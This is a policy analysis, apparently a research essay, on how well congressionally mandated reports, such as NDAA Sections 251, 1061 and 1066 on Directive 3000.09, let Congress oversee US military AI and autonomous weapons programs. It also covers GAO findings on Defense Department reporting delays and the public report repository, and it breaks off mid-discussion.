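# Do Mandated Reports to Congress Constrain Government AI Programs?

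## What a mandated report is and how it could restrain an executive

A mandated report is a report, plan, briefing or notice that a legislature orders the executive to send it. The US Congress orders many of these, and some now concern military AI. For example, Congress sets US defense policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and Section 251 of the fiscal 2024 act requires the Secretary of Defense to brief four congressional committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on reviewing and approving autonomous weapons. The Secretary must describe the change and explain the reasons for it. The order is one sentence long in AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI laws.

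The department had updated the directive early in 2023, for the first time since 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023). Section 251 leaves the Secretary free to rewrite it again. The committees may hear about a change only after it is made, and the section gives them no vote on it and sets no penalty for failing to report it. A reporting duty constrains an agency if it makes the agency do something it would otherwise not have done, or refrain from something it would have done. Whether a duty this light can do that depends partly on the kind of report Congress orders and partly on what people do with the report.

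### Kinds of report and their legal force

The provision that orders a mandated report is called a reporting requirement. *Defense Management* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits for Congress, sorts these requirements by timing into one-time, recurring and contingent.

A one-time requirement calls for a single document. In 2017, Congress gave the Secretary of Veterans Affairs 180 days to submit a plan for automating education claims. A recurring requirement calls for reports on a schedule. The provision in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* requires the Secretary of Defense to give the committees a yearly report, through 2029, listing the lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, rejected or exempted from review, and those still under review. Section 251 is contingent, meaning that an event triggers the duty. A briefing is required only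 if someone changes the directive, so a decade could lawfully pass without one.

Requirements also differ in what officials must provide. A notification is a short notice of one decision or event, due within a fixed number of days. Under the provision reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, whenever the department waives Directive 3000.09, the Secretary has 30 days to tell the committees in writing why, for which system and for how long. A certification is an official's signed statement that the facts meet a condition set in law, so a named person vouches for the claim. Longer documents include plans, studies and summaries of past activity. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff, counted 3,359 reporting requirements of all kinds in the laws of the 2017–2018 Congress, and one-time reports were the largest group. The Service's *Congressionally Mandated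 Reports* (2020) warns that no keyword search will find every requirement, partly because Congress words them in so many ways. Section 251, for example, is headed "notification" but orders a briefing.

A requirement in a statute binds the agency. Congressional committees also put instructions to agencies in the reports they write to accompany bills, which are separate from the mandated reports that agencies send to Congress. Marchsteiner (2021), in *Strategies for Identifying Reporting Requirements and Submitted Reporting to Congress*, explained that requirements in committee reports lack the force of law unless a statute incorporates them by reference. Agencies may comply anyway to stay on good terms with the committees that oversee them and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008), because they have to justify their budget requests every year.

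The legal difference may therefore matter less than it appears. A binding statute with no penalty could influence an agency less than a non-binding request from the people who write its budget. Those appropriators keep asking for more information. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee acknowledged modest improvement in how promptly the executive sends budget details, then recommended several new budget and reporting requirements to speed it up further.

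### Who sends, receives and checks the reports

The "congressional defense committees" in Section 251 are the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber. The armed services committees write the NDAA, which sets policy and authorizes spending but provides no money (Congressional Research Service, *FY2025 NDAA*, 2025). The appropriations committees write the bills that provide the money. An official who ignores these committees risks a new legal restriction from the armed services committees or a smaller budget from the appropriators.

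The Assistant Secretary of Defense for Legislative Affairs runs the process inside the Defense Department. Staff in that office search new laws and committee reports for requirements, assign each one to a part of the department and track the reply. GAO reported that new requirements rose from 513 in fiscal 2000 to 1,429 in fiscal 2020.

Unlike GAO, which audits the executive from outside, inspectors general work within it. The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* describes them as the internal audit officers of their agencies. They too report to Congress, and committees sometimes take up what they find. The Defense Department inspector general's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* describes one such case. The office's evaluators found that the department did not screen departing service members for suicide risk as federal and departmental guidance required. A Senate Armed Services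 subcommittee then invited the office to discuss the evaluation at a hearing in April 2022.

### Four ways a report could constrain an agency

The simplest way a mandated report could restrain an executive is by giving legislators facts they lacked, since they cannot object to a program they have never heard of. Before Congress passed Section 1066, officials had said little publicly about which weapons had been reviewed under Directive 3000.09 or how those reviews came out (DefenseScoop, 2024). The yearly lists would fill that gap. But the agency writes the report and may leave out what matters most. In 2026 the Defense Department sent Congress an update on its National Defense Strategy, and Tucker (2026) judged that it advertised accomplishments while masking depleted arsenals and a quiet retreat from European defense.

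Officials may also behave better because they expect to have to disclose their decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a duty to notify can discourage the executive from actions that might provoke a legislative response. For example, Section 1061 requires notice of waivers, so an official who is thinking of exempting a weapon from review knows that four committees will receive a written rationale within a month, and may decide that the ordinary review is less trouble. A required plan can similarly make an agency attend to a subject it would rather put off.

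This kind of restraint is hard to detect because, when it works, officials issue no waiver and Congress receives no report. Congress would also receive no report if officials never needed a waiver, or if they issued one and failed to report it. Officials might also avoid triggering the reporting requirement. Section 1061 covers waivers under Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive". Section 251 has no such phrase, so officials might be able to argue that replacing the directive outright doesn't count as modifying it.

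Congress sometimes gives a report legal force through a funding limit, which withholds money until the report arrives. The NDAA for fiscal 2018 barred the Army from spending more than half of that year's money for upgrading M113 armored vehicles until the Secretary of the Army submitted a strategy for the upgrade. Agencies must also send each new rule to both chambers and the head of GAO before it can take effect, and GAO has applied that requirement to a memorandum by a department's secretary. Legislators can also target officials personally. The Senate's draft NDAA for fiscal 2027 contains many reporting requirements and restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*).

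These devices give an agency a reason to report that does not depend on goodwill. However, they reward the agency simply for submitting a report. The Army's strategy had to cover five topics, including the vehicles' survivability and past costs, but a thin treatment of all five might have released the money as surely as a good one.

Finally, a report creates a record that other people can use later. Committee staff can draw hearing questions from it, auditors can check it against an agency's files, and a future Congress can hold officials to their predecessors' promises. These uses depend largely on access to the report. GAO publishes all its unclassified reports, but other agencies often don't have to publish theirs unless Congress requires it. Agencies can also stop producing public reports. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes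 the Defense Department's decision to end one series. The department says that cuts to its independent testing office will save money, while critics expect costly mistakes. Some legislators want more records kept. A draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would set up a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses in autonomous weapons and military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

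Congress sometimes requires reports for reasons other than restraint. The Congressional Research Service points out that members who disagree about giving the executive a new power may compromise by granting it with a duty to report. If Congress would otherwise have refused the power, this compromise loosens its control. Reporting requirements can also be symbolic. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) treats oversight as a series of actions that serve as both symbol and signal, and finds that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had supposed. Oversight in this broad sense can increase without further constraining the executive.

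### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) introduced the terms that most scholars now use for congressional oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators routinely examine agencies on their own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures that let others, such as whistleblowers, interest groups and constituents, bring complaints, and they respond when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that relying on alarms is more efficient, because patrols take a lot of resources, and that a Congress that does so has not abandoned its duty. In practice, committees do both. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, often in response to an alarm.

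Mandated reports don't fit neatly into either police-patrol or fire-alarm oversight. The yearly lists under Section 1066 are police-patrol oversight, except that the agency being overseen writes them. A contingent notification looks more like a fire alarm, since it is required only after a particular event. But the official who must send it is the one whose decision is in question, and that official has the least reason to do so.

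Congress depends more on an agency's own reports when few outsiders can see what the agency does. In 2018 Congress forbade the Secretary of Agriculture to close a field office of the department's conservation service without giving the agriculture committees 30 days' notice. If the Secretary had closed one without notice, local farmers would have found out and could have called their representatives. Few people outside the Defense Department would notice a waiver for an autonomous weapon. For programs like that, Congress has to rely on the department to report what it does, unless an insider speaks up.

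Scholars have long disagreed about whether such reliance is safe. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes one camp that assumes bureaucrats will systematically use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating power amounts to giving it away. Another camp assumes that extensive oversight is enough to contain the problem. Mandated reports challenge the second view because the agency supplies both the expertise and the evidence. Publishing the reports helps somewhat, because outsiders can compare them with what they know and raise an alarm.

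### From the wording of a law to a change in conduct

A mandated report's compliance, timeliness and influence are easy to confuse. Compliance is whether the report arrives, timeliness is whether it arrives by its deadline, and influence is whether anyone acts differently because of it. If the Secretary rewrites Directive 3000.09 and briefs the committees on day 29, within the deadline, the department has complied on time, but the briefing has not yet constrained anyone. If the Secretary instead drops a planned revision to avoid having to defend it, Section 251 has constrained the department even though there is no briefing to count.

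Auditors can count the reports that arrive and check their dates, provided they know which reports were due. They may not know this when a report is due only if a particular event occurs, because the agency often learns of the event before anyone else does. Measuring a report's influence is harder, because it requires comparing what the agency did with what it would have done anyway. Such evidence exists for other forms of oversight. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, concluded that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on agency behavior, but that finding does not extend to reports that lead to no hearing.

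Several steps lie between Congress's order and any change in an agency's conduct. Congress words the requirement, and the agency produces a report, which may or may not be informative and may or may not be read. Consequences may follow, and outside auditors may check the result. Each step has its own signs of constraint, along with weaker signs that people can mistake for them.

| Step | Evidence of constraint | Weaker evidence |
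|---|---|---|
| Wording | Officials must disclose something they had withheld, or cannot spend or act until they report | A long list of required topics |
| Production | Staff review a decision they would have left alone, or officials drop an action they would have had to report | The report arrives by its deadline |
| Content | The report contains unwelcome facts that Congress lacked and that independent records bear out | Every required heading has some text under it |
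| Reading | Members or staff use the report in questions, letters or bills | A committee logs its receipt |
| Consequence | The agency changes course because Congress withheld money, changed a law or credibly threatened to | A sharp exchange at a hearing |
| Audit | Auditors find a gap between the report and the agency's files, and the agency fixes the underlying problem | The agency agrees with a recommendation |

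A reporting requirement can still restrain an executive when one step fails. The funding limit on the M113 upgrade would have withheld half the money even if no one on the committees read the Army's strategy, and an official who fears disclosure may refrain from acting before anyone starts writing the report. But a report meant to work by informing legislators does so only if every step succeeds, from the wording of the requirement to the reading of the report, and a reader is willing to act.

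## What Congress now requires to be reported about military AI

Three of Congress's reporting requirements on military AI depend on Directive 3000.09: Section 251 (briefings on changes to the directive), Section 1066 (yearly lists of weapons reviewed under it) and Section 1061 (notices of waivers). If the directive does not apply to a system, these provisions do not require officials to report any decisions about it. The fiscal 2026 act also has requirements on advanced AI and on the assessment of AI models, which do not depend on the directive.

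### How Directive 3000.09 works

Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012 as Deputy Secretary of Defense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it does not prohibit autonomous weapons, although a number of news reports have said that US policy does. The directive classifies weapons by the role of the human operator rather than by how sophisticated they are. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With both kinds, the people who command and operate the weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about using force. That phrase refers to broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require a person to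 control it by hand. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ from one weapon or situation to another.

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers manually, and systems that are not weapons. Some of these exclusions, such as the one for unguided munitions, matter little for AI, but those for cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons matter much more. The directive does not cover a program that chooses its own targets inside an enemy's computer network, or software that recommends targets to a human commander.

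The department must test whether weapons covered by the directive work as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt to them. It must also test whether a weapon will stop, or prompt an operator for input, when it cannot complete an attack within the limits its commanders intended. If a weapon later changes the way it operates, for example through machine learning, the department must test it again.

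With some exceptions, senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development begins, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before the military fields it, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Vice Chairman must approve it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the reviewing officials may request a waiver, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain in *The NDAA* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI.

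Such a review produces test results, arguments for and against approval, and finally a decision. Section 1066 requires the Secretary to report only the decisions.

### Section 1066, clause by clause

Subsection (a) of Section 1066, the U.S. Congress's *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, requires the Secretary of Defense to submit a "comprehensive report on the approval and deployment" of these weapons. The first report was due by December 31, 2025, and another is due each year after that. The reports go to the four congressional defense committees, and the section gives the intelligence and foreign affairs committees no right to them.

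Subsection (b) sets out what each report must list:

- weapons that senior officials approved for use under the directive, with the dates
- weapons for which officials waived the senior review, with the dates
- weapons still under review
- weapons that officials reviewed and did not approve

The last list may be the hardest for Congress to get any other way, because a weapon that officials reject may never appear in a procurement request.

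The lists require little detail, however. The section's title refers to deployment, but none of the four items covers where the military has sent a weapon, how many it has, or whether anyone has fired it. The Secretary does not have to explain why officials approved a weapon or how it performed in tests. A committee could argue that the words "comprehensive" and "deployment" in subsection (a) call for more than names and dates, but it could not cite a specific item in support.

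The wording also leaves room for omissions. The first list covers weapons approved "for use", which excludes a weapon that has passed the review before development but has not reached the review before fielding. Officials might say that such a weapon is not under review either, and it could then stay off all four lists for years while engineers build it.

Section 1066 does not define "lethal autonomous weapon system", and the choice of definition affects which weapons the Secretary must list. The department's definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments*, includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The Congressional Research Service treats human-supervised weapons as a separate category from lethal autonomous ones. Under that narrower definition, the Secretary could leave out a defensive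 gun that fires on incoming missiles by itself unless a sailor stops it.

A year later, Congress widened three of the four lists through the fiscal 2026 act. Under the amendments in U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, the Secretary must also list weapons for which officials waived a legal review, weapons still under legal review, and weapons that were reviewed but not approved. In a legal review, lawyers check whether the military may lawfully use the weapon. The amendments became law in December 2025, the month the first report was due.

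Under subsection (c), the first report must cover "all relevant time periods, as determined by the Secretary", so the Secretary decides whether to go back to the original directive of 2012 or only to the revision of 2023. Each later report covers the time since the previous one. This is useful because a late report must also cover the extra months, so a delay doesn't leave a gap in the record.

Under subsection (d), the requirement ends on December 31, 2029, the same day as the fifth yearly deadline. If the department missed that deadline, officials could argue the next day that they no longer owed Congress a report.

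Subsection (e) requires an unclassified report but allows a classified annex. DefenseScoop described the unclassified form as notable for public transparency. But the section does not require anyone to publish the report, and it does not limit what the Secretary may move into the annex, so the unclassified part could be a few general sentences, with every weapon's name in the annex.

The department has disclosed little in the past, so that outcome is plausible. When the Congressional Research Service updated its primer in March 2026, almost three months after the first deadline, it wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them. A published list of approved weapons would have answered that question. The primer describes Section 1066 but does not mention any report sent under it. The department may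 still have met the deadline, since a report can reach the committees without becoming public.

### Waivers and changes to the directive

Congress put Section 1061's duty to report waivers into title 10 of the US Code, the permanent body of law on the armed forces, and gave it no end date. Unless Congress also extends the yearly reports under Section 1066, from 2030 the committees would still be told about weapons that skipped the senior review but would have no right to a list of those that passed it.

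A waiver notice also contains more than an entry on the yearly lists, because it must give the reasons for the decision. The committees therefore learn more about a weapon that skipped the senior review than about one that went through it. But the notice is due 30 days after the Deputy Secretary grants the waiver. Because waivers are for urgent needs, troops may already be using the weapon when the committees first read about it.

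Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the Secretary must state the "anticipated duration" of a waiver but does not have to tell the committees if it runs longer. Suppose the department grants a one-year waiver in March 2026 and keeps extending it until 2029. The committees would receive a notice by April 2026 and should see the waiver in that year's report. Later reports might not mention it, because they cover only the period since the previous one. Basumallik and colleagues propose that Congress require an update whenever officials extend a waiver, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

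On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum ordering the Secretary of Defense to update the directive by September 3 and review it every year after that. The order made a briefing under Section 251 more likely, because each change to the directive triggers one.

The Section 251 briefings would also help the committees interpret the other reports. The Secretary could lawfully shorten the lists under Section 1066 by rewriting the directive so that fewer weapons need senior approval. A committee that saw the number of reviewed weapons fall might conclude that the department was building fewer of them. If the Secretary had explained the change in a briefing, the committee would know to ask which weapons no longer needed a review.

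### Advanced AI and model assessments

The fiscal 2026 act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed up its adoption, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The most forward-looking, Section 1535, creates an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare the department for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee together.

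The steering committee must send Congress a report by January 31, 2027. The report must contain a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI and limiting its risks, and a forecast of the technical paths that could lead to AGI. It must also analyze how such systems would affect the department's networks and operations, and present a strategy with safeguards to keep people in charge of appropriate decisions. The steering committee must also assess how much progress adversaries might make on AGI and propose ways to counter them.

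These plans and forecasts could constrain the department by making senior officials settle on a policy they would otherwise have put off, but they need not reveal which systems the department already uses or how those systems have performed. Basumallik and colleagues think the work could turn into a box-checking exercise. The law requires the steering committee to meet only once every three months and provides no dedicated staff or budget, so the committee might meet three or four times before its report is due. Its members might leave the drafting to subordinates, who could cover the required topics and postpone the harder disagreements.

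Congress also has little way of knowing how the work is going. The department had to set up the steering committee by April 1, 2026, but it did not have to tell anyone when it did, and as of June 30 no public material showed whether it had. In March Senator Jim Banks wrote to the Secretary of Defense requesting a staff briefing within 60 days. The committee continues until the end of 2027 but has no reports to deliver after January.

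Section 1533, on model assessment, is better in this respect. It requires a team under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who leads AI policy in the department, to write a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the department uses. The framework must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles. The department must form the team by June 1, 2026, finish the framework by June 1, 2027, and assess its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. The defense committees must get a briefing within 30 days of each significant milestone, starting with the team's creation, so they can object while the work is still under way. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress use the same arrangement in future AI provisions.

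But a team that meets every milestone may still produce weak assessments. Congress set no minimum level of performance, and it left terms such as "governance structures" undefined. The timetable is also slow for this technology. Developers release new frontier models many times a year, so by the time an assessment is due, the department may have already replaced a model it was using when the act passed.

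The duty to assess also excludes some systems that Congress might most want to know about. It covers only "major" systems, which have at least 500 users a year in the department and are not used solely for research, development or testing. A powerful model that 40 planners use for a sensitive operation would not count. Basumallik and colleagues suspect that some of the most powerful systems will have few users, and they recommend that Congress ask how the department plans to assess them.

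Two smaller requirements in the same act fell due in the summer of 2026. The department had to brief the committees by August 1 on its "sandboxes", which are isolated computing environments where staff can try out AI tools. By June 16 it had to update them on a framework of security standards for AI contractors. The framework must weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the security risks. Secretary Hegseth had already strongly favored speed in a strategy memo that January, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A progress update would be of limited use to the committees unless they also asked how the department had weighed the two.

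### What Congress would learn about three systems

Consider how these provisions would apply to an autonomous munition, a semi-autonomous missile and a target-identification tool.

Suppose a munition can circle over a battlefield, pick out a vehicle and attack it with no further human decision. If it is in its final senior review when the Secretary sends the 2027 report, it belongs on the list of weapons under review. If officials then approve it, the 2028 report should give its name and the approval date. If the Deputy Secretary waives the review instead, the committees should get a written notice within 30 days, and the next yearly list should also include the munition. These requirements cover the munition fairly well until it is approved. But none of the three provisions on the directive requires a report if the munition later attacks the wrong vehicle, or if a software update changes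 its behavior and the department has to test it again.

The missile is a "fire and forget" weapon, which homes in on a target that an operator has chosen, and the directive counts it as semi-autonomous. According to the Congressional Research Service, some semi-autonomous weapons also need senior review. But Section 1066 covers only lethal autonomous weapons, so the missile would not appear on the yearly lists whatever the reviewers decided. Section 1061 is broader because it applies to "any waiver" under the directive. If the missile needed a senior review and the Deputy Secretary waived it, the committees should hear about the waiver, although they would not have heard about an ordinary approval.

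The third system is a tool such as Maven, the department's software for finding possible targets in imagery and other data. Maven is not itself a weapon, and people decide whether to attack what it finds, so the directive does not apply to it and officials have no approval or waiver to report. If at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, Section 1533 requires an assessment by January 2028. The committees would get a briefing on that milestone, but not necessarily the results for Maven.

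| Provision | Autonomous munition | Semi-autonomous missile | Target-identification tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1066 (yearly lists) | Yes | No | No |
| Section 1061 (waiver notices) | If officials waive its review | If it needs a review and officials waive it | No |
| Section 251 (changes to the directive) | Only the change in policy | Only the change in policy | Only if a change extends the directive to such tools |
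| Section 1533 (briefings on model assessment) | Only if its AI has at least 500 users a year | Only if its AI has at least 500 users a year | If it has at least 500 users a year, perhaps without its results |

A military can use the same software to choose targets for many different weapons, so the tool that Congress would hear least about may influence the most attacks. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). If they are right, an operator may approve the software's suggestions with hardly any check. The directive still would not class the tool as a weapon, so the committees would receive no report on it under the three provisions that depend on the directive.

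### The fiscal 2027 bill

Congress may soon change these requirements through the fiscal 2027 NDAA, but as of December 3, 2026 it had not passed the act, so the AI provisions in the House and Senate versions were still proposals. The House approved its version 216 to 212 on July 22. A week earlier, the Senate had voted 50 to 46 in favor of moving toward debate on its own version, but it needed 60 votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward passing the act together with a stopgap spending bill and said the text of a deal could be out that weekend, according to Rosenberg and Rainey's *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (2026).

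The House version comes closest to addressing the gap around Maven. Its Section 1513 would require the department to update its policies within a year, including Directive 3000.09, to cover AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), an article in the electronic warfare trade magazine JED. The new policy would need procedures for identifying which commander or operator was responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force.

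Even so, Congress might learn little about individual tools. Revising the directive would trigger a briefing under Section 251. If the revised directive required a review of targeting software, Section 1061 would probably cover any waiver of that review. The yearly lists would still omit the software, because Section 1066 is limited to lethal autonomous weapons. Congress would have to amend Section 1066 as well to add the software to the lists.

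The Senate committee's version would write the review process into law and set more detailed standards for the weapons. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the system would have to record the data and logic it used to choose targets, according to the Arms Control Association. Together with the proposed repository of failures and near misses, those records would document what happens after approval, which the enacted provisions largely do not cover. They would help Congress only if its committees or auditors could see them. The bill would also rely on the department's independent testing office to check that weapons work as intended, although the department's budget request that year would cut the office by two-thirds.

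The Senate text could make both Section 1061 and Section 251 less important. It does not directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still grant them. If not, there would be none to report under Section 1061. Under Section 251, the Secretary can now rewrite the directive's rules for autonomous weapons and brief the committees afterwards. If those rules were in a statute, the Secretary would first have to persuade Congress to change them. The contents of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) also list a section titled "Repeals of existing reporting requirements", so Congress may drop some reports in the same act that adds others.

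## How reports are produced, and how many arrive on time

After Congress puts a reporting requirement into law, the Defense Department has to identify it, assign it to an office, and write, approve and deliver the report. GAO studied this process for its February 2022 audit, which Congress ordered in the fiscal 2021 NDAA. The auditors read the department's rules and reform plans and interviewed officials from 11 of its components, including the Army, the Joint Staff and the offices of several under secretaries. Those 11 components accounted for more than 80 percent of the department's reporting requirements in fiscal 2020.

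Interviews of this kind are better evidence of why reports are late than of how many are late. GAO did not take a sample of requirements and check when each report reached Congress, and many of its figures are officials' estimates. It also left out requirements for classified reports.

### From the law to the committees

The process starts in the department's legislative affairs office, where staff manually enter each requirement they find, along with its legal citation and due date, into a tracking system. That system was already more than 20 years old when GAO looked at it. In fiscal 2020, staff logged about 27 new requirements a week, according to the department's own count, which leaves out any requirements they missed.

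Officials told GAO that finding the requirements and assigning them to components could take three to six months. Many components search new laws for their own likely assignments instead of waiting. Officials from seven of the 11 components said they could do this in days or weeks, which gave them more time to write. GAO called the two searches duplication, although component officials thought the overlap also helped catch requirements that one reader might miss.

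The legislative affairs office sometimes gives a requirement to the wrong component. Officials from one component said the office got more than 90 percent of assignments right. Three other components said they typically contested 10 to 20 percent, 10 to 25 percent, and 25 to 50 percent of theirs. These figures show that disputes are routine in some parts of the department, but they don't give a department-wide error rate, because they come from a few components and a component can contest a correct assignment. Officials blamed ambiguous wording in the laws, uncertainty about what Congress wanted, and doubt about which component was best placed to answer.

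Officials usually settle these disputes by email, and the tracking system records only the outcome. One official described requirements that the system showed as assigned to two offices. Without a record of the discussion, neither office could tell whether this was a mistake or whether Congress needed input from both. The yearly lists under Section 1066 could easily have the same problem, because several senior officials share the job of approving autonomous weapons.

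Once a component accepts a requirement, it assigns the work to one of its own offices. The Army, the Navy and the Office of the Secretary of Defense each use their own software to manage these tasks. None of it connects to the central tracking system, so staff copy the details across by hand. Five of the 11 components also keep a separate spreadsheet with notes, such as what Congress has already received on the subject.

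Amendments also cause confusion, because the central system identifies a requirement by its legal citation, which may no longer be the right one after Congress changes the law. Staff then have to compare several acts to work out what the department must now report. Congress amended Section 1066 the month its first report was due, so anyone preparing that report would have had to check two acts to know what it should contain.

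The finished draft goes to other offices for review and then to senior officials for signature. GAO gives no figure for how long this takes. The department prints an estimated cost on the cover of each report, but the estimate excludes the department-wide review and the work of identifying, assigning, tracking and delivering the report. If a report is overdue, the component decides whether to send Congress an interim report.

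Until the pandemic, the department delivered most reports on paper. It read the relevant statute as making paper the default, although the statute tells officials to provide an electronic copy. Congressional staff told GAO they could not easily find reports they had received earlier. In fiscal 2021, when much of the department was working from home, it delivered more reports electronically than on paper.

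Finally, the legislative affairs office closes the requirement in the tracking system, but only when it has the transmittal letter that accompanied the report to Congress. Component officials said that the office would not accept other proof of delivery, such as a courier's receipt, and that it sometimes closed requirements late. The system would then show a report as overdue even though Congress had received it on time. The system could also miss overdue reports, because a requirement that nobody found would never appear in it.

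### How an assignment delay uses up a deadline

Congress often sets deadlines by counting days from the date a law takes effect. President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 NDAA on December 18, 2025, and the department's update on security standards for AI contractors was due 180 days later, on June 16, 2026. The table shows how much of that time would remain after different delays within the range that officials gave GAO. It does not describe what happened to this update.

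| Time taken to find and assign the requirement | Date of assignment | Days left before the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, if a component finds it first | January 1, 2026 | 166 |
| Three months | March 18, 2026 | 90 |
| Six months | June 18, 2026 | None (two days overdue) |

The remaining days have to cover writing, review and signature. If clearance took 30 days, an office that received the task after three months would have 60 days to gather the facts and write. A dispute over the assignment would leave even less time. After a six-month delay, even a willing office would miss the deadline, because the update would already be late when the office was formally told to write it.

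A component that spots the requirement early can avoid most of this, but only if it correctly guesses that it will be assigned the report. That guess is easier for a report on Army vehicles than for one on AI security, which could go to the CDAO, the department's chief information officer or the officials who manage contracts.

Assignment delays matter less for some of the other AI requirements. Congress enacted Section 1066 about a year before the first report was due, so even a six-month delay would have left about six months to write it. But if the Deputy Secretary had granted a waiver in January 2026, the 30-day notice under Section 1061 could have come due before the legislative affairs office assigned it to anyone. In later years, the more likely problem is that officials handling an urgent waiver will forget a requirement from an earlier act.

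### What the department knows about late reports

The legislative affairs office can use its tracking system to look for overdue reports, but its officials told GAO that they did not track or report timeliness consistently. How much attention timeliness got depended on leadership's priorities. The officials also said that about two-thirds of the department's active requirements had no specific due date because they depended on a triggering event. For these, the office would first have to learn that the event had happened, which it cannot do from the tracking system.

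When GAO did its audit, the armed services committees had already begun to give the department spreadsheets listing the requirements in their bills and reports, with deadlines and the component that should respond. About 74 percent of the fiscal 2020 requirements were associated with those two committees. GAO expected the spreadsheets to significantly reduce the time needed to identify and assign requirements. But the legislative affairs office had not consulted the people who write the reports, and officials from 10 of the 11 components did not know the extent of its plans.

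GAO therefore recommended that the office consult the components, and that it set measurable goals, such as timeliness targets, and collect data to judge progress. The department agreed to both recommendations in 2022, but GAO still listed them as open in 2026. In December 2024 the Deputy Secretary of Defense issued a memorandum clarifying who assigns requirements. In September 2025 officials said they were revising the department's formal instruction on the process, but they had not issued the revision by February 2026. Officials had also updated the tracking system, but GAO was still waiting for evidence that the department had set goals and was collecting data to measure progress toward them.

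The process may be faster than in 2022, because the spreadsheets should save months of reading, but neither the department nor Congress can show that it is without those data.

### A public repository with large exemptions

Congress has also tried to let outsiders see which reports agencies send. The Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act, enacted in December 2022 as part of the fiscal 2023 NDAA, requires agencies to submit reports to the Government Publishing Office, which publishes them online. In 2021, according to Federal News Network, a coalition of 29 groups told the Speaker of the House that the bill would produce the first comprehensive list of reports due and show whether agencies submitted them on time.

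The act covers much less than that. The heads of the White House budget office and GPO set out its limits in a memorandum to agencies, Young and Halpern's *"Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act" Implementation Guidance* (2023). Agencies must deposit any report that a law requires them to send to the House or Senate as a whole, however old the law is. They must deposit a report that goes only to a committee if the law requiring it was enacted on or after December 23, 2022. They need not deposit any report that must go to the armed services, appropriations, intelligence or foreign affairs committees. Each agency decides whether its own reports are exempt.

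The reports on autonomous weapons under Section 1066 and the waiver notices under Section 1061 go to the armed services and appropriations committees, so both are exempt. The Defense Department could deposit the unclassified parts voluntarily, but the act does not require it to. The Congressional Record, the official daily account of Congress's proceedings, lists reports that arrive addressed to the House or Senate but, as Young and Halpern explained, not those sent directly to committees. A member of the public therefore cannot count on learning from the deposited reports or the Record whether the first Section 1066 report arrived.

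For other agencies, the repository is growing. Deposits began in October 2023, and in May 2026 GPO announced that the repository held more than 1,000 reports from 90 agencies, twice as many as 18 months earlier. Finding out how many reports are missing would require comparing the reports deposited with the reports due.

### Testing the repository against the official list

*Who is complying with the CMRA?*, a July 2026 presentation, describes an attempt to compare the reports due with the reports filed. The analysts extracted 3,297 mandates, meaning individual entries for reports owed, from a 476-page document that the Clerk of the House publishes, and 1,057 filings from GPO's repository. The two sources share no identification number, so the analysts had to work out which filing answered which mandate.

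The Clerk's document was difficult to read. Most of its text runs sideways, and the analysts' software at first skipped six pages with upright text. Those pages listed 47 mandates, including every one for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

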